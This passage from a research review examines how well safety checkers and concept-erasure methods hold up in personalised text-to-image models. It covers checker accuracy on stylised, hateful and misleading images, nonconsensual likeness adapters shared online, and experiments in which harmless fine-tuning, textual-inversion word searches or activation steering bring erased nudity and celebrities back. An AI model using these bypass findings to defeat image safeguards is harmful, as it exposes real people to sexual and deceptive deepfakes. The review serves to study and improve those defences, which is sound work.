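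F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful images that the checker flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect checker scores 1, or 100 percent. Given the 24-point drop, a developer shouldn't expect the figures in the table to hold for whatever an adapted model generates.

Other checkers categorise harms differently. *SafeVision* (2025) has a "Grotesque" category, which includes bloody injuries, suicide and animal corpses, and an "Adult Cartoon" category for sexual content in cartoons and animation. A separate cartoon category could help a checker with stylised output, because the checker has to learn to recognise sexual content in drawings.

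Some detectors work while the model is still generating the picture. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tests one on three versions of Stable Diffusion and seven kinds of harmful prompt, including violence, hate and self-harm. The detector's average accuracy was about 90 percent on each version. When set to catch 95 percent of the harmful cases, it also flagged 18 to 20 percent of the harmless ones on average, and 58 percent of them for illegal activity on version 1.4.

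Adapting a model may affect this kind of detector more than an ordinary image checker, because the detector takes its signal from the generation process, which fine-tuning changes. An ordinary checker uses only the finished image. The three versions tested were all base models, so the results don't show whether the detector would stay accurate on a fine-tuned one.

### Do checkers recognise harm in drawn or painted images?

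They do so less reliably, according to *UnsafeBench*. Qu and colleagues collected about 10,000 images, roughly half of them from the web and half from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled each image as safe or unsafe, and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 categories taken from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. Their agreement with one another was only moderate, so some of the labels are debatable. They then ran eight checkers on the collection. These are the F1 scores of five of them on sexual images:

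| Checker | Images from the web | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |

An F1 score doesn't show how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms. If Stable Diffusion's checker made equal numbers of each, it missed one in six of the unsafe web images, and one in six of its alarms on web images was false. On AI-generated images, both shares would be more than one in four.

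MultiHeaded is the only checker in the table that improved on AI-generated images, and the only one trained purely on them. NSFW Detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world images. The drop therefore seems to come more from the checkers' training data than from anything that makes generated images impossible to judge.

Qu and colleagues sorted the misclassified images into groups to find out what was causing the errors. They found many AI-generated pictures of nudity in an artistic style that had passed as safe, which rarely happened with realistic nudity from the web. Grids of several smaller pictures were also misclassified, so artistic style accounts for only part of the gap.

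They then tested the effect of style directly. They took realistic sexual and violent images that NSFW Detector, NudeNet or another checker, Q16, had classified correctly, and used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, from barely noticeable to obvious. They discarded any image whose content had also changed. The checkers generally classified fewer images correctly as the painting effect got stronger.

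This experiment comes closest to testing stylisation, because the subject stayed the same while the style changed. However, the researchers had only 17 of the original images left after discarding the altered ones, and they tried only one artistic style. They did not test Stable Diffusion's own checker. They also did not use a style adapter, although one that makes everything look like an oil painting would plausibly cause the same difficulty.

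Better training data helps. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned an open vision-language model on their own collection and tested it on five other datasets, where it reached an average F1 of 0.836. That was about the same as GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model. On the one dataset of AI-generated pictures, it scored 0.675, which was higher than GPT-4V's 0.577 but still low. Google took the same approach with ShieldGemma 2 and included styles such as pixel art and pointillism in its generated training images, but it doesn't report accuracy for each style.

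Checkers also make the opposite mistake and block art that is harmless. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three nudity checkers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They counted every artwork as safe. The table gives the share of each set that the checkers flagged:

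| Checker | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble, wrongly flagged the fewest artworks but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive about nudity and no better at telling art from pornography. Loosening a checker's threshold to stop it blocking paintings will probably also let more pornography through.

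All three checkers flagged the contemporary works more often than the WikiArt ones, perhaps partly because two thirds of the contemporary works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The contemporary works had also already been censored by platforms, so they were probably more likely than most art to be flagged.

Qu and colleagues found that checkers missed painted nudity, while Riccio and colleagues found that checkers blocked it, mostly because the two studies label artistic nudity differently. NudeNet flagged 8 percent of the WikiArt nudes. Riccio and colleagues treat artistic nudity as safe, so they count NudeNet as right 92 percent of the time. If all of those nudes were labelled unsafe, the same result would be a miss rate of 92 percent. Qu and colleagues chose to judge images by what they show, though they acknowledge that whether unsafe content is still unsafe once it has become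 art is an open question. A company that runs a stylisation service has to decide how to label such images before it can say whether its checker works.

People who build training datasets also run into these false alarms. *MONET* (2026) used three nudity detectors, including one from Bumble, to filter its large open collection of captioned images. It describes one group of the images rejected by the Bumble detector as mostly mild or even safe, typically showing nudity in sculptures and paintings. Another detector, Falcon, rejected many images that were not clearly unsafe.

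None of these studies measures how often checkers block harmless cartoons. They deal with artistic nudes, which contain at least some nudity. The nearest evidence is an example that Rando and colleagues relay, in which Stable Diffusion's checker matched abstract images to its concepts for nudity and for children. The checker can therefore flag a picture with no body in it, but this example doesn't show how often it would block a harmless cartoon.

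### Why prompt filters miss learned words and reference pictures

A prompt filter checks only the text, so it returns the same result for the same prompt in a base model and an adapted one, however different the two images are, even though personalisation is meant to change the image.

DreamBooth stores the rare string's new meaning in the generator's weights. A prompt filter doesn't check those weights, so it can't detect what the string now refers to. A list of banned names doesn't help either, because the user never has to type the person's name.

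Textual inversion stores the new meaning in the embedding of a made-up word, so a filter that reads only the typed prompt can't detect it. A method that works on embeddings, as SAFREE does, has a better chance because it could compare the new embedding with those of unwanted words. But the search that produces the embedding doesn't keep it close to ordinary words with the same meaning, so distance from a banned word is weak evidence that the new word is harmless.

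Some adapters work without a special word in the prompt. Once loaded, a style adapter can change every picture the model makes, so even "a portrait of a woman" will give a different result.

A reference picture bypasses the text prompt. If a user uploads a photograph and asks the model to put "this person" on a stage, the prompt doesn't reveal who the person is. A classifier could check the image, but the photograph may well be an ordinary portrait. The harm can come from combining the photograph with the prompt, for example if the finished picture shows someone speaking at a rally they never attended.

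Checking each part separately can't catch that. Even ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time, and its developers say it is not designed for conversations that mix text and pictures. They also say it does not cover harm that comes from text placed over an otherwise harmless image, as in many memes.

Only the finished picture shows the combined effect of the prompt, the adapter and the reference, so a service that allows personalisation needs an image checker even if it has an excellent prompt filter.

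### Hateful images

Stable Diffusion's checker has no concept for hate, so a hateful image will normally pass unless it also looks sexual. ShieldGemma 2 accepts a written rule against hateful images, but Google did not fine-tune it for that rule.

In *UnsafeBench*, hate was one of the categories that checkers handled worst. It includes hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, and pictures that compare groups of people to animals or objects. Five of the eight checkers covered it, and the best of them, Q16, reached an F1 of only 0.533. GPT-4V, which was the strongest checker overall, scored 0.423. The two failed in opposite ways:

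| Checker | Hateful images missed | Safe images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 30.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4V | 14.4% | 42.5% |

These rates and the F1 scores imply that this part of the test had about five safe images for every hateful one. At that ratio, fewer than three in ten of the images GPT-4V flagged were hateful. Hateful images would probably be much rarer on an ordinary image service, so an even smaller share of its flags would be correct there.

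Both checkers did worse on AI-generated images than on web images. Q16's F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.336, and GPT-4V's from 0.556 to 0.254. Fifty-eight hateful pictures got past both checkers, including some with neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. GPT-4V is now several generations old, and current models may recognise these symbols more often.

Hate is difficult to recognise because so much of it depends on what the viewer already knows, whereas nudity is much easier to define by what is visible. Someone who has never come across a particular antisemitic caricature may see only an odd cartoon.

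Personalisation adds to the problem because it can produce new versions of a known hateful image. DreamBooth and textual inversion can learn a meme from examples, and the user can then make variants that target a particular person or community. A checker that recognises the original may not recognise a variant with a different style and victim. *UnsafeBench* has no separate test of images from personalised models, so it doesn't settle whether checkers miss these variants.

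### Misleading images and real people

A misleading picture may contain nothing offensive. For example, a fake photograph of a mayor shaking hands with a convicted fraudster shows two people in suits. It could do serious damage if it appears as news a week before an election, but may deceive nobody if a satirical magazine prints it with a clear label.

An image checker has to give identical pictures the same score, even if one is used to deceive and the other isn't. More training can't change this, because the picture doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases. Deception depends on who is shown, whether the event took place, and how somebody presents the picture. Whether a picture wrongs the person in it also depends on consent. A checker could compare faces with a list of well-known politicians, which would be useful during elections, but it couldn't have such a list for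 everyone whose photograph is online. Even if it recognised a mayor in a picture of a handshake, it couldn't tell whether the handshake happened.

The closest thing to a test of filters on misleading images is the "Deception" category in *UnsafeBench*. GPT-4V's F1 in this category was 0.827 on images from the web but only 0.422 on AI-generated ones, and Q16's fell from 0.762 to 0.384. In the "Political" category, GPT-4V's F1 instead rose from 0.605 to 0.909. Political subjects are often visible, but recognising that a picture is political is different from recognising that it is false. The researchers also labelled the images by looking at them, so the test covers only visible deception. A convincing false picture of a private person at a party would be very unlikely to be labelled deceptive.

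Adapters that reproduce real people are common. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai for models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, 80 percent of which also had a LoRA tag. The models were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many creators wrote that they had needed only about twenty photographs.

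Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux hosted on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,000 were for generating an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those people were women. These likeness models made up 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 percent of the Flux variants. The researchers found no sign that anyone depicted had consented.

It is harder to say how many of these models are for making sexual pictures. Among the celebrity models on Civitai, 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy" and 0.2 percent "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Some creators asked users not to make sexual images, but Hawkins and colleagues found no descriptions of filters or other measures to prevent them.

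In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Data from Wagner and Cetinic (2025), who studied adapters on the site in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, showed that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models.

Many of these models continued to circulate. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in 4chan threads devoted to sexual deepfakes, and found 156 LoRAs targeting 141 female celebrities. Mentions of adapters, models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, soon after the Civitai ban, and the researchers suggest some of the sharing may have moved to the forum. They call their counts lower bounds because their software tended to miss indirect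 references.

Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* also documents 4chan users sharing LoRAs of Olympic athletes and a local news anchor. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, describes the targets of sexual deepfakes widening from celebrities to ordinary people. A checker based on a list of famous faces therefore looks less and less useful.

No published study has tested how a retained filter handles the pictures these adapters make. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and worked from names, tags and descriptions. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text, not pictures. Their numbers show how easy it is to get a likeness adapter, but not how often a filter would block its output.

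Judging by its design, Stable Diffusion's safety checker would probably block a photorealistic nude of a real woman, even if she had consented to it, but allow a fake picture of her fully clothed at a political rally.

Some checkers tend to miss painted nudity, but a painted nude can still be recognisable and humiliating. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) lists style transfer, alongside face swaps, among the techniques that start from an image of a real person and that someone could misuse to make intimate images.

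Since filters can't determine whether someone has consented, Hawkins and colleagues propose that hosts ask for evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's rules require consent for such models. Hawkins and colleagues read its policy as banning any content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly all likeness models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, from July 2025, reports that the policy doesn't explicitly forbid them. It adds that some could have legitimate uses, such as mocking Vladimir Putin, but that the great majority depicted female celebrities.

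Civitai had banned those 5,000 models, and users had then uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face later removed some likeness models but was still hosting tools that targeted senior political figures, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce by reading model pages, because users had given the 5,000 models names such as "LORA" and "Test model", and nothing on the pages showed that the models reproduced real people.

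## Does harmless fine-tuning undo safety training?

Harmless fine-tuning often undoes part of a model's safety training, and in some experiments has undone nearly all of it. The outcome depends heavily on how the developer suppressed the content and on which images the user then trains on. A hundred celebrities stayed erased almost perfectly after fine-tuning with one erasure method, but nearly all of them came back with another. Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion models released in 2022. There are fewer tests of newer models, and their results are harder to interpret.

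The experiments follow the same basic plan. Researchers apply safety training to a model and count how often it still produces the suppressed content. They then fine-tune it on images that contain none of that content and count again. Some studies also fine-tune the original model, without the safety training, as a comparison, because fine-tuning on cartoons, for example, may itself change how often a model produces nudity.

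### How the erasure methods suppress a concept

Four erasure methods come up repeatedly in these experiments: ESD, SDD, UCE and MACE.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs only the name of the concept. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and gets two noise estimates from it, one with the concept's name c as the prompt and one with no prompt. It then trains a second copy so that its estimate for c matches this target:

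ε*(z) − η · (ε*(z, c) − ε*(z))

The asterisk marks the frozen model's estimates, and η sets the strength. If one number in the estimate is 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", the prompt raises it by 0.3. With η set to 1, ESD trains the new model to lower the number by 0.3 instead, from 0.2 to −0.1, so that the prompt steers the picture away from nudity.

SDD, introduced in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023), has a simpler target. It trains the model to give the same estimate for the concept's name as for no prompt at all, which is 0.2 in the example. The word "nudity" then has no effect on the picture.

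Unified concept editing (UCE) calculates new weights for the keys and values in cross-attention directly, rather than training the model gradually. An erased name then produces the same key and value as a more general term or blank text. For example, a film star's name might have the same effect as the words "a celebrity".

MACE (mass concept erasure) combines a calculated edit with training. The edit targets the words around the concept, because the text encoder mixes traces of a name into the other words of a phrase such as "a portrait of [name]". MACE then trains a LoRA to weaken the connection between the concept and the image.

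Later experiments have shown that fine-tuning can undo ESD even when users aren't trying to circumvent it. This contradicts the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

### How much unsafe content comes back?

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, tested ESD and SDD, which they had helped to invent. They used these methods to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on one of three sets of cartoon images. The Pokémon set shows creatures and no people, and the Naruto set shows characters from the manga series. The third set contains 1,000 illustrations from Danbooru, an anime site that also hosts explicit material. The researchers checked by hand that no image in any set showed overt nudity, but they chose Danbooru as a borderline case, and some images in that set are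 suggestive.

They tested each model on four sets of prompts, two of which ask for nudity outright, and used the detector NudeNet to find exposed body parts. The table shows the percentage of images in which it found any, averaged over the four sets:

| Safety training | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
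| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

Every figure for the safety-trained models rose after fine-tuning, but none reached the original model's level. The rise in the Pokémon column is the most striking, because a model can't learn nudity from pictures of cartoon creatures.

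Fine-tuning on Pokémon reduced nudity even in the original model, from 56.5 to 47.0 percent (first row), so the loss of protection in ESD with LoRA should be measured against 47.0. Safety training had put ESD 42.5 points below that level, and fine-tuning closed 7.5 points of that gap, or 18 percent. On Danbooru, it closed 43 percent. For SDD with LoRA, the figures are 41 percent on Pokémon and 71 percent on Danbooru.

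Most of the increase came from prompts that ask for nudity. With ESD and LoRA, fine-tuning on Danbooru raised the rate from 8 to 50 percent on a set of explicit prompts, but only from 2 to 8 percent on a set of clean prompts about people. SDD did worse on the clean prompts, where its rate rose from 1 to 19 percent, close to the 23 percent for an original model fine-tuned on the same images. Someone who trains on mildly suggestive art could get nudity without asking for it.

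Kim and colleagues warn that NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, and they advise readers to ignore small differences. Most of the increases in the table are too big for such errors to explain.

The damage was slight, though, when Kim and colleagues applied ESD by full fine-tuning and then trained a LoRA on Pokémon. A classifier rated 9.20 percent of images unsafe before the LoRA and 8.92 percent after it, while the share with detectable exposed body parts rose from 1.80 to 2.28 percent. When they used LoRA for both steps, the share rated unsafe rose from 3.90 to 20.02 percent, and the share with exposed body parts rose from 0.74 to 5.78 percent.

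The mild LoRA result is probably closer to ordinary practice, because a hobbyist usually adds a LoRA instead of retraining the full model, which a developer can afford to do. This is a single result for one erasure method and one set of images, so it doesn't show that LoRAs are safe. But it suggests that the larger increases in the table may overstate the effect for a typical user.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* relies on software to judge the images, but He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used human judges in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*. They used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on Naruto images in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Each model made one image for each of 50 prompts from the collection by Schramowski and colleagues, which covers violence, hate and self-harm as well as nudity. Stable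 Diffusion's image checker was running, so some images came out black.

| Fine-tuning | Without UCE: unsafe | Without UCE: blocked | With UCE: unsafe | With UCE: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Full | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 14 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| DoRA | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

UCE cut the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2, but fine-tuning raised it to 8, 11 or 5. Models without the UCE edit produced 8, 14 or 6 after the same fine-tuning, so by this count very little of the benefit survived.

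The blocked images make the result less clear. The checker blocked 7 images before fine-tuning, 4 after LoRA and none after the other two methods, which He and colleagues interpret as a further loss of safety. But the annotators saw only black squares in place of these images, so they couldn't tell what the images showed. If every blocked image counts as unsafe, the edited model made 9 unsafe images before fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA, and 8 and 5 after the other two methods, so only LoRA made it less safe.

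He et al. conclude that DoRA reverses edits most strongly, followed by LoRA, but their tests for unsafe content found more unsafe images after LoRA (11) than after DoRA (5). The ranking fits some of their other tests better, such as tests of edits that make the model draw a different object from the one in the prompt. With only 50 images per model, a change from 2 unsafe images to 5 could easily be chance, so the safety results alone can't support a ranking.

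### Do other erased concepts return?

Developers also erase particular people, characters and artistic styles. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured four kinds of content before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on harmless images of a similar kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on 250 images of ten other celebrities. The table shows how often, in percent, the erased content appeared when they prompted for it:

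| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Hate, violence, harassment and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | Erasure broke the model |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

After fine-tuning, the celebrities and objects that ESD had erased returned almost completely. Most of the celebrities also returned with the other three methods in the study, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS. With EraseDiff, the three kinds of object appeared 0.2 percent of the time after erasure and 99.5 percent of the time after fine-tuning.

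Fine-tuning undid much less of MACE's concept erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest return of erased concepts across all four MACE tasks, but the figure for objects fell. The Iron Man results are based on few images, and the increase for MACE is within their margin of error.

UCE's results barely changed on any task, but that is little reason to prefer it, because it had hardly suppressed the unsafe content before fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues selected prompts that had produced inappropriate images at least 70 percent of the time, and after UCE the rate was still 64.9 percent. UCE seems to work best when a concept is tied to a specific word, such as a name, but violence can appear in a picture without any particular word in the prompt.

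The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Suriyakumar and colleagues tested three of the methods. With ESD, the share of images showing recognisable celebrities rose from 29.1 to 92.9 percent, and the share of unsafe images rose from 15.5 to 78.0 percent. With UCE, the celebrity share stayed at or below 0.4 percent. Iron Man stayed erased with ESD and UCE but came back in 16.7 percent of images with SDD.

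Portraits of other celebrities are fairly closely related to portraits of the erased celebrities, although Suriyakumar and colleagues call their fine-tuning images unrelated to the erased concepts. This makes their result less surprising than the Pokémon result but more relevant to personalisation, since anyone who adapts a model to a friend's face trains it on portraits.

They also found that an erased concept can appear when nobody asks for it. After fine-tuning, one model from which they had erased cars drew a car when they asked for an airplane. This happened in less than 1 percent of 2,000 prompts for every method they tested.

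In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased Van Gogh's style and golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using UCE, two versions of ESD, and Receler, which adds small erasing modules to the model. They then fine-tuned each model in ten stages, starting with images of things most like the erased concept. They counted a concept as having returned once a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of images and the images matched the prompt about as well as the original model's did.

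One of the eight erasures, golf balls with UCE, failed from the start, because the classifier still recognised golf balls in 80 percent of images. Of the other seven, four held, while the erased concept returned in three. With the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged, golf balls returned after only 50 fine-tuning images and Van Gogh's style returned in the sixth stage. With the version that changes only cross-attention, golf balls returned in the fourth stage and Van Gogh's style never did. Receler kept both concepts suppressed.

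Aladawi and colleagues found mixed evidence that erased concepts return after fine-tuning, although they state in their introduction that this happens even with unrelated data. An artist who asks a developer to erase their style might get lasting protection from one version of ESD and temporary protection from another.

Kim and colleagues also used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style, which partly returned after fine-tuning on cartoons. They measured how closely images matched the titles of his paintings. The score fell from 0.313 to 0.171 after erasure with LoRA, then rose to between 0.186 and 0.214 after fine-tuning. They consider the measure imperfect because a Van Gogh drawn as a simple cartoon matches the title less well even if his style is plainly visible.

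Another test used ESD to suppress harmful content more generally. A classifier flagged 82.0 percent of the original model's images as inappropriate, and ESD with LoRA reduced this to 41.4 percent. Fine-tuning on the cartoon sets raised it to between 60.3 and 70.1 percent, so the problem isn't limited to nudity.

Some safety training corrects a bias instead of removing a concept. He and colleagues used UCE to balance the genders in pictures of six occupations. The edit moved their score for "CEO" from 0.88 to 0.50. Fine-tuning the edited model then moved it to 0.70 with full fine-tuning, 0.63 with DoRA or 0.42 with LoRA. Across the six occupations, each method moved the score by 0.115 on average.

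The paper defines this score as the distance from an equal split, so zero would be ideal. But the figures make more sense as the share of one gender, with 0.5 as an equal split, because the edit moved most of them close to 0.5. On that reading, full fine-tuning undid about half of the correction for CEOs. LoRA moved teachers from 0.53 to 0.24, so fine-tuning can also create a new imbalance.

### How much fine-tuning does it take?

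In several of these experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to begin undoing safety training. When Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a version of MACE that had erased ten celebrities, the erased faces began to return after only 20 training steps. Their main tests used 1,000 steps.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of Pokémon images from 5 to 848. With the larger sets, the share of unsafe images kept growing throughout training, reaching about 70 percent in some runs for SDD. With the smaller sets, it rose sooner but later declined, because the model fitted its few training images so closely that it produced less of anything else. A personalised model trained on five photographs could therefore be less safe partway through training than at the end.

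In their runs, nudity also came back before the model had properly learned the cartoon style. A user who stops training early to preserve the original model's behaviour may therefore get a model that produces nudity again but hasn't properly learned the style. In the one example that He et al. followed through training, the safety edit instead wore off at about the same time as the Naruto style appeared. They used a different erasure method and judged a single prompt, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

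There is little evidence on personalisation itself. Kim and colleagues report that after they used DreamBooth to fine-tune a safety-trained model on a specific person's face, the model could generate nude images of that person. They withheld the results for ethical reasons, so there is no rate to compare with the figures for cartoons.

He and colleagues, however, found that DreamBooth preserved edits better than the other kinds of fine-tuning. In the gender test, it changed the score by only 0.057 on average. But they describe their version as learning one new token while every other weight stays frozen. That is closer to textual inversion than to the original DreamBooth, which retrains the model. The finding therefore fits the expectation that textual inversion leaves safety training intact, but it is weak evidence about ordinary DreamBooth.

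It is also unclear whether LoRA weakens safety training less than full fine-tuning does. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two after applying eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six methods held up better under LoRA, four held up worse, and one scored the same. However, the LoRA runs went through the training images one to three times and the full fine-tuning runs ten to twenty times, so some of LoRA's apparent advantage may come from less training.

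### Do newer models lose their safety training too?

Some harmless fine-tuning does undo safety training, although the losses measured so far are mostly smaller or less certain. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1 dev, an open-weight model from 2024, on Pokémon images, and asked it for portraits signed by the artist before and after. The share of its pictures with a signature rose from 3 percent to 25 percent, even though none of the Pokémon images contains one. After fine-tuning on Danbooru, where a few images do have signatures, the share was about 30 percent.

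Signatures are harmless, but this experiment shows that fine-tuning can bring out something a newer model almost never drew, even on request. It doesn't show that fine-tuning broke a safeguard, because Black Forest Labs had not published details of the model's safety training, and outsiders can't tell whether the company had suppressed signatures on purpose. Kim and colleagues also saw more explicit images after fine-tuning FLUX.1, but they show selected examples and give no rate.

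He et al. applied UCE to FLUX.1 schnell, a faster version of the model, and had people judge images from 50 prompts. The number of unsafe images fell from 11 to 3 after the edit, then rose to 7 after fine-tuning. Without the edit, the fine-tuned model produced 9 unsafe images. Most of the benefit was gone after fine-tuning, but here too the difference is only a few images.

Alam and colleagues ran a broader test, which included Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on everyday photographs, on similar photographs with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, and on a mixture of artistic and medical images. They give each result as a robustness score:

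R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Here Δ is the change in the percentage of harmful images. If fine-tuning changes nothing, Δ is 0 and R is 0.5. R is below 0.5 if the model became more harmful and above 0.5 if it became less harmful.

| Base model | Method | Everyday photographs | Captions in other languages | Art and medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ESD | 0.559 | 0.300 | 0.640 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | UCE | 0.850 | 0.620 | 0.860 |
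| FLUX | ESD | 0.682 | 0.315 | 0.650 |
| FLUX | UCE | 0.910 | 0.630 | 0.880 |

By Alam and colleagues' own formula, ten of these twelve scores show no increase in harmful images, although they describe a general collapse of safety that persists across generations of models. Both exceptions are for ESD after training on captions in other languages, and the increase there is small. A score of 0.315 corresponds to a rise of about 0.8 percentage points, which would take ESD on FLUX from 5.2 percent harmful images to about 6 percent.

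Stylisation gave similar results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. After fine-tuning on artistic images, including cartoons and imitations of oil painting, only three of the eleven erasure methods scored below 0.5.

These scores need caution because some of them don't fit the formula. With the SalUn method, only 0.2 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images were harmful. Since that figure can't fall below zero, SalUn's score on the same prompts could never exceed about 0.55, yet the paper reports 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA. The scores may still be a rough guide to which methods last longer, and they match Suriyakumar and colleagues' finding that UCE lasts longer than ESD, but they are not a reliable measure of how much safety a newer model loses.

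Moving an erasure method to a newer model can be difficult even before fine-tuning. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that researchers designed and tested most of these methods on first-generation Stable Diffusion, and that models that learn a velocity, such as FLUX, need extra care. UCE on SDXL often gave He and colleagues grey or noisy pictures, so they left that combination out. Alam and colleagues report good image quality from the same combination, so the problem may lie in the implementation.

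Apart from the FLUX.1 dev experiment, all of these tests used safety training that the researchers had added themselves. None tested the safety training that Black Forest Labs built into FLUX.2. A company's safety training may survive fine-tuning better than a published erasure method, since it can draw on more data and several rounds of testing, or it may fail in the same way. An outside group could find out by giving FLUX.2 the same prompts before and after training a harmless LoRA on it.

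## Why does suppressed content return?

Suppressed content probably returns because safety training leaves much of it in the model's weights, and later training on harmless pictures strengthens visual features that those pictures share with it. There is good evidence that the content remains in the weights, but the evidence for the role of shared features is weaker. Shared features also don't fully explain why some erasure methods prevent the content from returning much better than others.

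Researchers have offered four explanations, which can all be true at once:

- Hidden knowledge: safety training hides a capability without deleting it, so a small change to the weights can expose it.
- Reversal: the fine-tuning update learns part of the reverse of the safety update.
- Shared features: erased and harmless concepts use some of the same features, so training on one revives the other.
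- Narrow safety: the model is safe with exactly the weights its developer released, but not with slightly different ones.

### Is the content still in the model?

Some of the suppressed content must survive erasure, since training on pictures of cartoon creatures was enough to bring nudity back.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. They erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in less than 5 percent of images for every method. They then used textual inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, to search for a new word that would bring the concept back. With this word, the classifier recognised the concept in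 71 percent of images from models erased with UCE. It did so in only 0.6 percent for gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to be bad at drawing the concept, but that model also drew unrelated things much less accurately.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) took signals measured in the original model and added them to the erased model's internal activity as it generated images, without changing its weights or prompts. Nudity came back in 48 to 77 percent of test images across five erasure methods, compared with at most 6 percent when they added random signals of the same kind. Most objects came back too, but most styles and copyrighted characters didn't. Since the signals came from the original model, they may have supplied some of the missing content. Nor does a concept's failure to return prove that it was deleted. Van Gogh's style never came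 back in this test for the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged, but fine-tuning undid the same version's Van Gogh erasure in the experiment by Aladawi and colleagues.

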